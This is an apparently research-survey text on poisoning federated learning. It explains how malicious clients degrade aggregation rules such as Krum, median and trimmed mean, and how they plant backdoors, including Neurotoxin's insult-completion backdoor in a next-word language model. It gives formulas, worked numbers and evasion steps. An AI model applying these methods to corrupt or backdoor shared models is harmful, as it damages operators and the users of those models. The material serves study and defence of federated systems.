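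Fang and colleagues tried subtler noise by fitting a normal distribution to the clients' values for each parameter and having 20 of 100 clients send random draws from it. On handwritten digits, a neural network's error rate stayed within one percentage point of normal under all three rules. The draws resembled honest values but scattered in all directions, so they largely cancelled out. Zhang and colleagues note that noise and sign flipping can still do noticeable harm where the server uses only basic outlier detection. To get past a robust rule, malicious clients have to send updates that look ordinary and all push the model in the same direction.

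### Staying within the normal spread

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, realised that honest updates differ enough to hide a consistent push. Earlier defences assumed that an attacker must make large changes. Instead, their malicious clients all send the honest mean, shifted slightly in every parameter:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal},j} = \mu_j - z\sigma_j$$

Here $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for parameter $j$. The attacker wants the largest $z$ that still leaves enough honest values further from the mean than the malicious value. The malicious value is then in the middle of the sorted list and becomes the median.

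Suppose 12 of 50 clients are malicious.

1. A majority of 50 is 26, so the attacker needs 14 honest clients to lie beyond its value.
2. There are 38 honest clients, so the other 24 can lie on the near side. That is 24/38, or 63.2% of them.
3. In a normal distribution, 63.2% of values lie on the near side of a point 0.34 standard deviations from the mean, so $z$ is about 0.34.

In the general form that Zhang and colleagues give, with $\phi(z)$ for the share of a normal distribution below $z$,

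$$z_{\max} = \max_z \left( \phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f} \right)$$

The formula in the first version of Baruch's paper divides by the total number of clients instead of the number of honest ones, which allows a larger shift. For the paper's example of 24 malicious clients out of 50, it gives $z = 1.75$, while the formula above gives 1.43.

A shift of 0.34 standard deviations also gets past Krum. Suppose the model has $d$ parameters whose honest values vary independently with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. A typical honest update then lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the mean, while the malicious one lies only $0.34\sigma\sqrt{d}$ away. In units of $\sigma^2 d$, the squared distance is about 2 between two honest updates, about 1.12 between an honest update and a malicious one, and zero between two malicious updates, which are identical. Krum scores each update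 by summing its squared distances to its 36 nearest neighbours. A malicious update's neighbours are 11 copies of itself and 25 honest updates, so it scores about 28, while an honest update scores about 61. Krum selects the update with the lowest score, so the server picks a malicious one.

The harm builds up over many rounds because the malicious shift has the same sign every time, while random differences between honest updates mostly cancel. Suppose honest clients would raise a parameter by $0.1\sigma$ per round on average. With the malicious value as the median, the parameter instead moves by $0.1\sigma - 0.34\sigma = -0.24\sigma$. After ten rounds it would be $2.4\sigma$ below its starting point instead of $1\sigma$ above it. As the parameter drifts, honest updates in the opposite direction grow larger, and it settles only where their average reaches $0.34\sigma$. The model stops improving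 there, with every parameter somewhat off its best value. The effect is greatest late in training, when honest updates have become small compared with the differences between them.

Baruch and colleagues report that 20% of clients were enough to lower accuracy by 50% on CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the model replacement tests. The conference version of *A little is enough* (2019) reports the same effect with less than 25% of clients on CIFAR-10, the similar CIFAR-100 and the MNIST set of handwritten digits. The attack also worked against Bulyan, a rule that selects updates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean to them.

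The attacker can estimate $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ from the updates its own clients compute honestly, which works in the IID setting that Baruch and colleagues studied. Non-IID data makes the estimate less reliable, but it also makes honest updates vary more, which leaves the attacker more room to shift its own.

Plain averaging resists this attack better than the median does. If 12 of 50 clients shift their values by $0.34\sigma$, the mean moves by $12/50 \times 0.34\sigma = 0.08\sigma$, about a quarter as far as the median does.

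### Reversing the direction of training

Most guarantees for robust rules limit the distance between the server's result and the honest mean. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) argued in *Fall of Empires* that distance is the wrong thing to limit, because training only makes progress if the server's result points in roughly the right direction. They measured direction with the inner product, which multiplies two updates entry by entry and adds the results. If the honest mean is (3, 1) and the server's result is (−1, 1), the inner product is −3 + 1 = −2. A negative value means the step makes the model worse on average, even if the server's result is close to the honest mean.

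Their attack, inner product manipulation, sends a multiple of the honest mean with the sign reversed:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = -\varepsilon\mu$$

Xie's attack is sign flipping with a size chosen to suit the server's filtering rule. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both this attack and Baruch's, A Little Is Enough, as the honest mean $\mu$ plus a multiple of an attack direction, which is $-\mu$ for Xie and $-\sigma$ for Baruch. For example, adding $-1.1\mu$ to the mean gives $-0.1\mu$, a short step in the opposite direction from the honest mean.

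Against the median, the attacker wants a large $\varepsilon$. Suppose three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, so the server moves the parameter the wrong way. With one fewer malicious client than honest ones, the median is always the most extreme honest value on the attacker's side. Xie and colleagues proved that its expected value is then at most

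$$\mu - \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n - f - 1}}$$

when $\mu$ is positive. They tested 25 clients, 12 of them malicious, on CIFAR-10. For those numbers the fraction is $0.29\sigma$, so the median points the wrong way on average once the honest mean falls below $0.29\sigma$ in every parameter. A model that is converging will eventually reach that point, because the honest mean approaches zero while random differences between clients remain.

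Against Krum, the attacker wants a small $\varepsilon$. Near convergence the honest updates scatter around a mean $\mu$ close to zero, so a malicious update of $-0.1\mu$ lies in the middle of them, and the identical malicious updates also count as each other's nearest neighbours. The proof that this attack defeats Krum requires more than 884 honest clients when $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but Xie and colleagues defeated Krum with 11 malicious clients and only 14 honest ones, starting the attack after 100 passes through the training data.

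These conditions are demanding, since the attacker must know every honest update and control almost half the clients, and the honest clients must all draw from the same data. The result mainly shows that a proof about distance doesn't guarantee that a model will learn.

### Choosing the worst update for each rule

Fang and colleagues turned the attack into an optimisation problem. In each round, the attacker works out whether each parameter would rise or fall without interference and records the answers as a list $s$ of +1s and −1s. It then looks for the malicious models that push the result as far as possible the other way:

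$$\max \; s^T (w - w')$$

where $w$ is the global model the server would have produced without the attack and $w'$ is the one it produces with it.

Against Krum, the attacker starts from the current global model $w_t$ and moves every parameter by the same amount $\lambda$, opposite to the direction $s$ it would move without an attack. This gives $w_t - \lambda s$. One malicious client sends this model, and the others send near-copies to make Krum more likely to select it. To choose $\lambda$, the attacker starts with a value at least as large as any that could work, simulates Krum, and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the malicious model.

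When the server uses the median or the trimmed mean, the malicious clients send values just below the lowest honest one if the parameter would have risen, or just above the highest if it would have fallen. This works even though the trimmed mean discards every malicious value. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and send low values, a server with $\beta = 20$ drops the 20 lowest values, all malicious, and the 20 highest, all honest. It then averages the lowest 60 of the 80 honest values. If the honest values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the result is about $0.42\sigma$ below their mean.

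An attacker who can't see other clients' updates can estimate their mean and standard deviation from its own clients' honest results. To attack the median or trimmed mean, it sends values three to four standard deviations to one side of the estimated mean. If the estimates are accurate, there is about a 90% chance that none of 80 honest clients has a value more than three standard deviations from the mean on that side.

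The tests used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. All 100 took part in every round, and the data was divided unevenly by label. The attacker knew the aggregation rule. The table gives the error rates of neural networks in percent. "Partial" means the attacker saw only its own clients' data and models, and "full" means it saw every client's.

| Dataset | Rule | No attack | Random noise | Partial | Full |
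|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 | 77 |
| | Trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 | 23 |
| | Median | 6 | 6 | 28 | 32 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Krum | 16 | 16 | 90 | 91 |
| | Trimmed mean | 10 | 10 | 26 | 28 |
| | Median | 9 | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| CH-MNIST (bowel cancer tissue) | Krum | 29 | 30 | 73 | 81 |
| | Trimmed mean | 17 | 25 | 69 | 69 |
| | Median | 17 | 20 | 57 | 63 |
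| Breast cancer records | Krum | 3 | 4 | 17 | 17 |
| | Trimmed mean | 2 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| | Median | 3 | 3 | 17 | 18 |

Krum did worst on the image datasets because the server adopts one client's entire model, so an attacker whose model is chosen controls every parameter. Its 90% error rate on Fashion-MNIST is no better than random guessing among ten classes. In most tests, the partial attack did nearly as much damage as the full attack, which sees every client's data, and this makes the results more relevant to real attackers. The breast cancer test is the weakest evidence because it divided 455 training records among 100 clients, leaving each with four or five.

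Attackers benefit from knowing the server's aggregation rule. Fang and colleagues found that an attack built for one rule can also harm others, to varying degrees. Two years later, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr reported in *Manipulating the Byzantine* that Fang's attacks had no noticeable effect unless the attacker knew the rule. They also found that the attacks were weak on IID data and on highly unbalanced data, and worked mainly on the kind of artificial data split that Fang's group had used.

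### Min-Max and Min-Sum

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr wanted an attack that works against any rule. Robust rules tend to reject updates that lie far from the rest, so they let the malicious update go as far as possible in a harmful direction while keeping it no further from honest updates than those are from one another. The malicious update is

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \mu + \gamma p$$

where $p$ is a fixed direction, such as the exact opposite of the honest mean, and the attacker searches for the largest permissible $\gamma$. In the Min-Max attack, the limit is the greatest distance between any two honest updates:

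$$\max_i \lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

Min-Sum keeps the sum of squared distances from the malicious update to all honest updates below the largest such sum for any honest update. One pair of unusual clients can therefore loosen the Min-Max limit considerably, but affects the Min-Sum limit less.

In the five-client example, the two honest updates furthest apart are 0.10 and 0.40, a distance of 0.30. A malicious update within that distance of the highest honest value can go no lower than 0.10, so it can do little harm. In a model with many parameters, it can move much further. Under the assumptions of the earlier Krum calculation, two honest updates are about $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$ apart, which allows a malicious update to lie $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the mean. That is as far as a typical honest update and about three times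 as far as A Little Is Enough goes with 12 malicious clients in 50. The malicious updates all push in the same direction, while the honest ones spread out in random directions.

The researchers tested their attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10, Purchase (shopping records) and FEMNIST (handwritten characters divided by writer). On CIFAR-10, attackers who could see only their own clients' updates and didn't know the server's rule lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points. A version tailored to the rule lowered it by 45.6 points. Under the same conditions, Baruch's attack lowered it by 30.0 points and Fang's by 11.8. Knowing the rule therefore mattered much less than choosing the direction and size of the update well.

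Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) say in *XFED*, a paper mainly about a newer attack, that Fang's attacks and those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr typically need about 20% of clients to be malicious. They reran Min-Max on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 10 of them malicious. Under the median rule, accuracy fell from 82.4% to 61.9%. This 20.5-point loss is still severe, but less than half the headline reduction originally reported.

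*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) compares these attacks in a setting where 9 of 25 clients are malicious and the data is IID. The table gives final CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent. Guessing would score 10%, and the best defence in the comparison kept accuracy near 60%.

| Rule | A Little Is Enough | Inner product manipulation | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
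|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 52.3 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 23.5 |
| Median | 34.8 | 14.0 | 10.9 | 10.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 40.5 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 10.0 |
| Krum | 23.7 | 48.0 | 17.7 | 10.0 |

The plain mean did best against A Little Is Enough, as expected from the arithmetic above. For inner product manipulation, Shome and Eiers used a large multiplier, $\varepsilon = 10$, which turns the plain average into −2.96 times the honest mean. The attack also defeated the median, but the model kept most of its accuracy under Krum. This fits Xie's finding that Krum is vulnerable to short reversed updates, not long ones.

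But results on one dataset don't carry over reliably to another. On Fashion-MNIST, Krum reached 89% accuracy against the A Little Is Enough attack, while the plain mean reached only 55%. Under the Min-Max attack, the plain mean reached 82% and Krum only 10%. An operator who switches from averaging to a robust rule may therefore do better or much worse, depending on an attack they can't foresee.

### Do these attacks survive longer local training?

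The experimental set-up may make Min-Max and Min-Sum look more effective than they are. *FedReview* (2024), a paper on a defence, reports that both attacks are ineffective in practical federated learning even when the server applies no defence.

The reason lies in the size of $\gamma$. If the harmful direction is the opposite of the honest mean, the malicious update becomes

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \mu - \gamma\frac{\mu}{\lVert \mu \rVert} = -\left(\frac{\gamma}{\lVert \mu \rVert} - 1\right)\mu$$

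This is sign flipping again, with the expression in brackets as the multiplier. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server takes a plain average, the model moves backwards only when the multiplier exceeds 4, which requires $\gamma$ to be more than five times the length of the honest mean $\mu$. If $\gamma$ is only 1.2 times that length, the malicious clients send $-0.2\mu$ and the average is $0.8\mu - 0.04\mu = 0.76\mu$. Training then slows by about a quarter but continues in the right direction.

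The maximum multiplier $\gamma$ depends on how much honest updates differ relative to what they have in common. After a single training step on a small batch, the differences can be many times larger than the common part. Clients that train longer move further in a shared direction, which would leave the attacker with a smaller $\gamma$. *FedReview* notes that earlier tests of Min-Max and Min-Sum usually used single gradients or only a few training steps.

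In the experiments by Fang, by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, and by Shome and Eiers, clients took one training step per round. Federated averaging normally has clients take many steps per round to reduce communication. The large accuracy losses in these studies are good evidence that the robust aggregation rules have a weakness, but they may be larger than the same attacks would cause when clients take many steps.

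### Fake clients and a fixed direction

All of these attacks need many malicious clients, and most need them to pool information. To control 20% of a million phones, an attacker would have to break into 200,000 of them and keep them in contact with one another. Several later attacks are designed to avoid some of these requirements.

MPAF, which Cao and Gong introduced in 2022, uses fake clients that the attacker runs on emulators or virtual machines. The attacker needs no genuine data or access to other clients' updates. They pick an arbitrary target model with poor accuracy, and in every round each fake client sends a greatly enlarged update that points from the current global model towards the target. Because all the fake clients use the same target, their updates reinforce one another.

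PoisonedFL, which Yueqi Xie, Fang and Gong presented in 2025, also uses fake clients but keeps their updates consistent from round to round. When an attack recalculates the harmful direction every round, later updates can cancel earlier ones. If the direction were random each time, 100 steps of length 1 would move the model only about 10 units from its starting point, compared with 100 units if every step went in the same direction. In PoisonedFL, the attacker therefore chooses a random sign for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout. The attacker adjusts only the size of the updates, based on how the global model responds, and doesn't need to know the honest updates or the aggregation rule.

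Mouri and colleagues tested both MPAF and PoisonedFL in their CIFAR-10 experiment, using fake clients as the malicious 20%. Under plain averaging, MPAF reduced accuracy from 86.5% to 10%, the level of random guessing. It did much less damage under robust rules, lowering accuracy by 8.9 points with the median and 8.3 with the trimmed mean. PoisonedFL lowered accuracy by 38.2 points with the median and 50.9 with the trimmed mean, but only 3.5 with Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum that averages several selected updates.

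Shome and Eiers saw the same pattern with PoisonedFL. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 13.9% with the median and 10.0% with the trimmed mean, but stayed at 57.4% with Krum. This is probably because malicious values can always pull a median or trimmed mean slightly to one side, and these small pulls add up when the attacker keeps pushing in the same direction. Krum rejects a whole update if it lies too far from the others.

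Fake clients still have to join the system, and an attacker would need 250,000 of them to make up 20% of the total alongside a million genuine phones. Mouri and colleagues consider this requirement the weak point of both attacks, because an operator can require each client to prove that it is a genuine device. A hospital network would be even harder to fill with fake clients, because every participant has a known identity.

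### Changing only a few parameters

The attacks described so far alter every parameter. *Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this wastes effort and makes malicious updates easier to detect, because some parameters matter much more than others. Its method confines an existing attack to a small connected part of the neural network, called a pill.

The attacker first searches the global model for a small set of important parameters, varying the search pattern so that the server can't predict which ones are chosen. The attacker then applies an ordinary attack, such as sign flipping or Min-Max, to those parameters only. Finally, the attacker inserts the poisoned parameters into an estimate of an honest update, cuts their links to the rest of the network, and adjusts the magnitude of both parts until the whole update resembles an honest one.

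A rough calculation shows why this is harder to detect. In a model with a million parameters, a typical honest update lies about $1{,}000\sigma$ from the mean. If the attacker shifts 10,000 parameters by $3\sigma$ each, the update moves only $3\sigma \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 300\sigma$ from the mean. Each chosen parameter shifts almost nine times as far as in the 50-client example of A Little Is Enough, but the whole update lies slightly closer to the mean. A rule that measures overall distance is therefore unlikely to reject it.

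Guo and colleagues combined the pill with four attacks: sign flipping, Min-Max, and Fang's attacks on Krum and on the trimmed mean. They tested each attack with and without the pill on three datasets and nine aggregation rules, including plain averaging. On average, adding the pill more than doubled the global model's error rate over the attack alone, and in some cases raised it sevenfold. These multiples can make small effects look large, because an increase in error from 3% to 21% is sevenfold, as is one from 12% to 84%.

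With the pill, the attacker doesn't have to alter the whole model, but it still needs several hijacked clients with real data. The attacker uses their data to train the model it builds the pill from and to estimate what an honest update looks like.

### Attackers that never communicate

Mouri and colleagues designed XFED for malicious clients that don't communicate with each other. They imagine malware that spreads to many phones, recognises when a phone is taking part in federated learning, and alters the update before the phone sends it. Each copy uses only its own phone's data and the global models that phone has received.

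Each malicious client computes an honest update $\Delta$, then moves it in the opposite direction by a distance $\mu_X$:

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \Delta - \mu_X \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With IID data, honest updates tend to point the same way, so malicious clients that reverse their own updates will push in roughly the same direction without coordinating. Choosing how far to push is harder. Min-Max bases the distance on the differences between honest updates, which a lone client can't see. XFED instead uses the changes in the global model from one round to the next, which show how large a step the server has recently accepted.

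For each parameter, the client takes the median of the past changes and adds $\lambda$ times the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. The length of the resulting vector is $\mu_X$. Mouri and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 4. Suppose a one-parameter model has changed by 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.30 and 0.10 in the last five rounds. The median is 0.10. The distances from it are 0, 0.02, 0.02, 0.20 and 0, and their median is 0.02. The client therefore uses 0.10 + 4 × 0.02 = 0.18. If its honest update is 0.11, it sends 0.11 − 0.18 = −0.07.

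The table shows by how many percentage points each attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. The older attacks had an advantage because Mouri and colleagues gave them the updates of all malicious clients, and also gave Fang's attack the aggregation rule.

| Rule | Accuracy without attack | A Little Is Enough | Fang | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL | XFED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
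| Plain mean | 86.5 | 38.9 | 72.2 | 22.1 | 76.5 | 62.4 | 76.5 |
| Median | 82.4 | 18.8 | 34.6 | 20.5 | 8.9 | 38.2 | 26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4 | 38.6 | 52.4 | 16.0 | 8.3 | 50.9 | 51.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 81.6 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 20.6 | 6.4 | 3.5 | 21.9 |

Under each of the three robust rules in this table, another attack did more damage than XFED, although Mouri and colleagues conclude that XFED outperforms existing attacks in almost all cases. XFED came close to the best attack under the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, even though its clients knew less than those in most of the other attacks. It was ahead of the other attacks against several newer defences. One exception was FLTrust, which gives the server a small trusted dataset to compare updates with and kept XFED's damage on CIFAR-10 to 8.8 points.

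XFED still needs a large share of malicious clients in most of these tests, though on MNIST 5% was enough to get past several of the newer defences. Each client must also receive the global model often enough to measure how much it usually changes. That is realistic for a hospital that takes part in every round. But Mouri and colleagues also simulated 50,000 clients, of which the server selected 500 per round. A phone in such a system would be selected to receive the model only about once in 100 rounds. Unless it could obtain the versions in between, it would have very few consecutive changes to calculate a safe distance from.

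## How is a backdoor planted, and how long does it last?

To plant a backdoor, an attacker has to teach the model one extra behaviour without changing the others. That behaviour also has to last, because the attacker's clients may take part in only a few rounds, and honest clients go on training the model long afterwards.

### What sets a backdoor off

Backdoors differ in what activates them, and this determines who can use them and how easily honest training removes them.

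| Kind | Example | What the attacker does later |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen inputs | The model labels one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker | Submits that picture |
| Natural feature (semantic) | Cars with a racing stripe become birds | Finds or photographs such a car |
| Added pattern (artificial) | Any image with a small white patch gets the attacker's label | Edits the image before the model sees it |
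| Rare inputs (edge case) | Airliners in Southwest Airlines colours become trucks | Finds a picture of such a plane |

The categories overlap. Southwest's colours are a natural feature, but they also count as an edge case because honest clients have almost no pictures of Southwest planes. The sentence about pasta from Astoria is both semantic and rare. An added pattern applies most widely because it works on any image, but the attacker must be able to alter the input.

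### One client and a few chosen inputs

The narrowest of these goals is to make the model misclassify a single image. Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* with ten clients, one of them malicious, all taking part in every round. The attacker tried to make a model trained on Fashion-MNIST classify one image of a sandal as a sneaker. The data was IID, which makes a malicious update easier to spot.

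The attacker trained on the mislabelled sandal and multiplied the resulting change by ten to cancel the averaging. The global model gave the sandal the wrong label with 63% confidence by round 2 and 99% by round 4. The model still converged to good accuracy on ordinary pictures. Ordinary data poisoning failed completely, even with 1,000 copies of the sandal in the attacker's training data.

A server that inspected individual updates could have caught this attack in two ways. It could add each update to the global model and test the result's accuracy. With the attacker's update, the result was always more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the global model. The server could also compare the distances between updates. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore gave the attacker a second objective, to do well on ordinary data while staying close to the honest clients' average update from the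 previous round. When trained on both objectives, the attacker's update passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds.

Alternating between the objectives worked better. In each pass over its data, the attacker

1. trains briefly on the mislabelled sandal,
2. multiplies only that change by the boosting factor,
3. trains for about ten times as many steps on the stealth objective, starting from the boosted model.

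The update then passed both checks in almost every round, but the attack took slightly longer to work, with confidence in the wrong label at 17% in round 2 and 88% in round 4. The attacker made up most of the delay by assuming that the honest clients would send the same combined update as last time and adjusting its own update to allow for it. This raised confidence to 47% and 100%.

This attack differs from model replacement mainly in boosting only the malicious part of the update instead of the whole update. Suppose ordinary training would raise a parameter by 0.05 on every client and the backdoor needs a further 0.02. If one of ten clients multiplies its whole change by ten, it sends 0.70. That adds 0.07 to the average and the other nine clients add 0.045, so the parameter rises by 0.115, well above the intended 0.07. If the client boosts only the malicious part, it sends 0.05 + 0.20 =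 0.25, and the parameter rises by exactly 0.07. The attack can therefore begin early in training, when honest updates are still large.

The same approach got past two robust aggregation rules. Krum chose the malicious update in 26 of 40 rounds. A boosting factor of only 2 was enough because Krum doesn't average updates, so the attacker had little need to offset those from other clients. Against median aggregation, the attacker needed no boosting, and the model gave the wrong label with about 90% confidence in 11 of 14 rounds. But the attacker was present in every round of these tests, so they show how quickly one client can plant a behaviour and provide little evidence of what happens after that client leaves.

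### Backdoors on rare inputs

Sun and colleagues found that a limit on update length stopped a backdoor in handwritten 7s, partly because honest clients held plenty of 7s with the right label. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, responded by choosing inputs that honest clients rarely hold. They call a set of examples $p$-edge-case if the probability of drawing each input from the real data is above zero but at most some small number $p$. They exclude inputs that never occur because a server can recognise them more easily.

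Collecting such examples took little effort. For CIFAR-10, the researchers downloaded 245 pictures of Southwest Airlines planes, shrank them to the dataset's image size and labelled them "truck". They set aside 49 for testing and rotated the remaining 196 to make 784 training images. For handwritten digits, they took 7s from Swedish church records and labelled them "1". For text, they collected positive tweets about the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos and labelled them "negative".

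An attacker can use an ordinary trained network to check how rare a candidate is. The attacker records the second-to-last layer's outputs for normal examples and fits one Gaussian cluster per class to them. A candidate is rare if its output lies far from every cluster. By this measure, the Swedish digits were far less probable than standard test digits.

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of using the examples:

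- **Data only:** the attacker mixes edge cases with ordinary examples and trains normally.
- **Projected training:** the attacker also pulls its model back at intervals to within a fixed distance of the global model, so that the update stays under the server's limit.
- **Projected training with replacement:** the attacker trains within a much smaller distance and then scales the update up to the limit.

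In the main tests, one attacker took part every ten rounds. With a carefully chosen distance, both projected attacks got past norm bounding, Krum, Multi-Krum and a rule based on the geometric median. The data-only attack also worked against norm bounding, but more slowly. It failed against Krum on CIFAR-10 because training on the plane images produced an unusually long update.

Wang's digit test most directly challenges the findings of Sun's group. Both studies used the same writers and the same number of clients per round. When an attacker appeared once in ten rounds, Sun's backdoor was weak even without a defence. Wang's attacker appeared just as often and succeeded despite a limit of 2 on the length of updates. Lengths aren't strictly comparable between models, but much of the difference comes from Wang's use of 7s from Swedish church records, which no honest client held.

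Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving some of the edge cases, correctly labelled, to honest clients. The attack weakened as the honest clients' share grew. It was still fairly strong when they held half of the examples, and weaker when they held 90%. The attack can therefore work when honest clients have some correctly labelled edge cases, but those examples must be scarce.

The attacker's mix of edge cases and ordinary data also matters. Too few edge cases give a weak backdoor, while using only edge cases produces an update that stands out. The group reports good results when edge cases make up more than half of the data, although its own digit attack used 66 edge cases and 100 ordinary images. Wider networks were easier to attack than narrow ones, so an operator could use a narrower model to make attacks harder, but would lose main-task accuracy.

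### Can anyone rule a backdoor out?

*Attack of the Tails* also gives three mathematical results. They don't prove that backdoors are unavoidable and undetectable, although people often cite them as proof.

The first links backdoors to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to change the model's answer. Suppose an alteration no larger than $\varepsilon$ is enough to produce the attacker's answer on every edge case. Then, under certain conditions, a change to the weights $W_l$ of a single layer will produce the same answers on the unaltered edge cases without changing the answers on ordinary examples.

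The proof turns this into a set of linear equations. Each example reaches layer $l$ as a list of numbers $x$. The attacker needs a change $D$ to the weights such that $Dx = 0$ for every ordinary example, and such that $Dx$ equals the effect of the adversarial alteration for every edge case. A solution exists if no example's list is a combination of the others, and its size is at most

$$\lVert D \rVert \le \varepsilon \frac{\sqrt{m}}{\rho}$$

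where $m$ is the number of edge cases and $\rho$ measures how distinct the lists are. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 100 edge cases and $\rho = 5$, the change need be no larger than 0.2. If an edge case looks almost the same as an ordinary example inside the network, the equations make nearly contradictory demands and the change has to be large. That gives the attacker another reason to choose unusual inputs.

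The independence condition limits how many examples the theorem can cover. A layer that receives 1,000 numbers can keep at most 1,000 examples independent, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its old answers on the rest. It also assumes a fully connected network, and it shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a client can get them past the server.

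The second result, on detection, is that checking whether a network matches the correct labelling function on every possible input is NP-hard, even for a defender who has that function, so no known method is fast in every case. This worst-case result leaves open whether a defender can find the backdoors that attackers actually plant.

According to the third, a backdoor can occupy such a tiny region of the input space that gradient-based methods will almost certainly miss it. The construction assumes that inputs are spread evenly over a cube, which real images are not. The proof sketch also mistakenly uses the set of points whose coordinates average at least 1/2, which fills half the cube. A cut-off of 3/4 would fix this. With that cut-off and 784 coordinates, the number of pixels in a small digit image, a standard bound shows that the region fills less than one part in $10^{42}$ of the cube.

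### Splitting, optimising and confining the trigger

An attacker who controls the trigger has more freedom in designing it. The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Chulin Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, splits a trigger pattern into fragments. Each malicious client trains on images that carry only its own fragment, and the attacker later uses the whole pattern to activate the backdoor. No single client's data contains the full trigger, which should make the attack harder to trace.

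This depends on which attackers the server selects in the same round. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs many backdoor attacks under the same conditions, points out that the original tests had the server select all the attackers together. Suppose four clients each hold a quarter of the pattern and the server picks 10 of 100 clients at random. It will pick all four together about once in 19,000 rounds. With random selection, DBA did worse than a single fixed pattern with the same number of pixels, the reverse of the original finding. It improved when Dao and colleagues restored the original selection scheme.

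Other attacks fit the trigger to the current model. In A3FL, one malicious client adjusts the pixels of a small patch until the patch pushes its copy of the model towards the attacker's label, then shares the patch with the other malicious clients. It trains the patch against an adversarial version of the model to try to account for differences between the local model and the future global one. IBA, a related attack, trains a second neural network to generate the trigger.

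These methods make it hard to distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example. Dao and colleagues found that optimised triggers had success rates of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attackers had poisoned anything. The poisoned updates may therefore account for only 40 points of a reported 100% rate, and removing the backdoor would still leave the attacker with a trigger that often works. The published A3FL code also let altered pixels take values between −2 and 2, when the valid range was 0 to 1. Correcting this made the attack considerably weaker.

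A third approach changes only part of the network. Zhuang and colleagues observed in 2024 that most of a backdoor's effect depends on a few layers, and they poison only those. An attacker could find them by copying layers one at a time from a clean model into a backdoored one and checking which copies make the backdoor fail. The rest of the update can then come from normal training, so the whole update looks more like those of other clients. The pill attack, which lowers accuracy, uses much the same idea.

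### Why honest training erases a backdoor

Honest clients can remove a backdoor without knowing about it. Their training adjusts the parameters that the backdoor shares with the main task, even if they hold no examples that contradict the backdoor.

Honest training undoes the attacker's change faster in some parameters than in others. In the earlier one-parameter example, the attacker raised a value from 0.50 to 0.80. If honest training undoes 5% of the remaining change in each round, half of it is gone after about 14 rounds, but at 0.5% per round this takes about 138 rounds. An attacker who can put the backdoor into parameters that honest training changes slowly can therefore make it last about ten times as long without sending a larger update.

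Dao and colleagues found that a high server learning rate let attackers plant a backdoor quickly, but honest clients also erased it quickly once the attack stopped. At a rate of 0.1, the backdoor took longer to plant but lasted longer. They suggest a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

### Using parameters that honest clients rarely change

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that plants the backdoor in parameters that change slowly. It relies on the observation that a small number of parameters account for most of the length of a typical honest update. The attacker uses the previous round's combined update to predict which parameters will move most in the next round, then trains the backdoor into the others. In a model with a million parameters and a 5% cut-off, the attacker avoids the 50,000 that moved most and trains the remaining 950,000. The method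 adds a single line of code to an existing attack.

The main test used next-word prediction on Reddit posts, with 8,000 clients, 10 of them taking part in each round. The server limited the length of updates as tightly as it could without slowing honest training. One malicious client took part in every round for a fixed period and then left. Zhang and colleagues measured the backdoor's lifespan, which they define as the number of attack-free rounds before its success rate falls below 50%.

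| Trigger | Ordinary attack, 40 rounds | Neurotoxin, 40 rounds | Ordinary attack, 100 rounds | Neurotoxin, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "People in [place] are" | 11 | 67 | 55 | 235 |
| "[Skin colour] people are" | 17 | 70 | 108 | 173 |
| "Roads in [place] are" | 18 | 54 | 159 | 173 |

The attacker wanted the model to finish these phrases with insults. After 40 rounds of ordinary attack, the success rate for the first trigger fell to zero within 24 attack-free rounds. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above zero for more than 170. Neurotoxin's advantage is largest when the attacker has had little time and the trigger words are common, and it almost disappears for the third trigger after 100 rounds of attack. Main-task accuracy started at 16.65% and stayed between 16.3% and 16.6% under both attacks.

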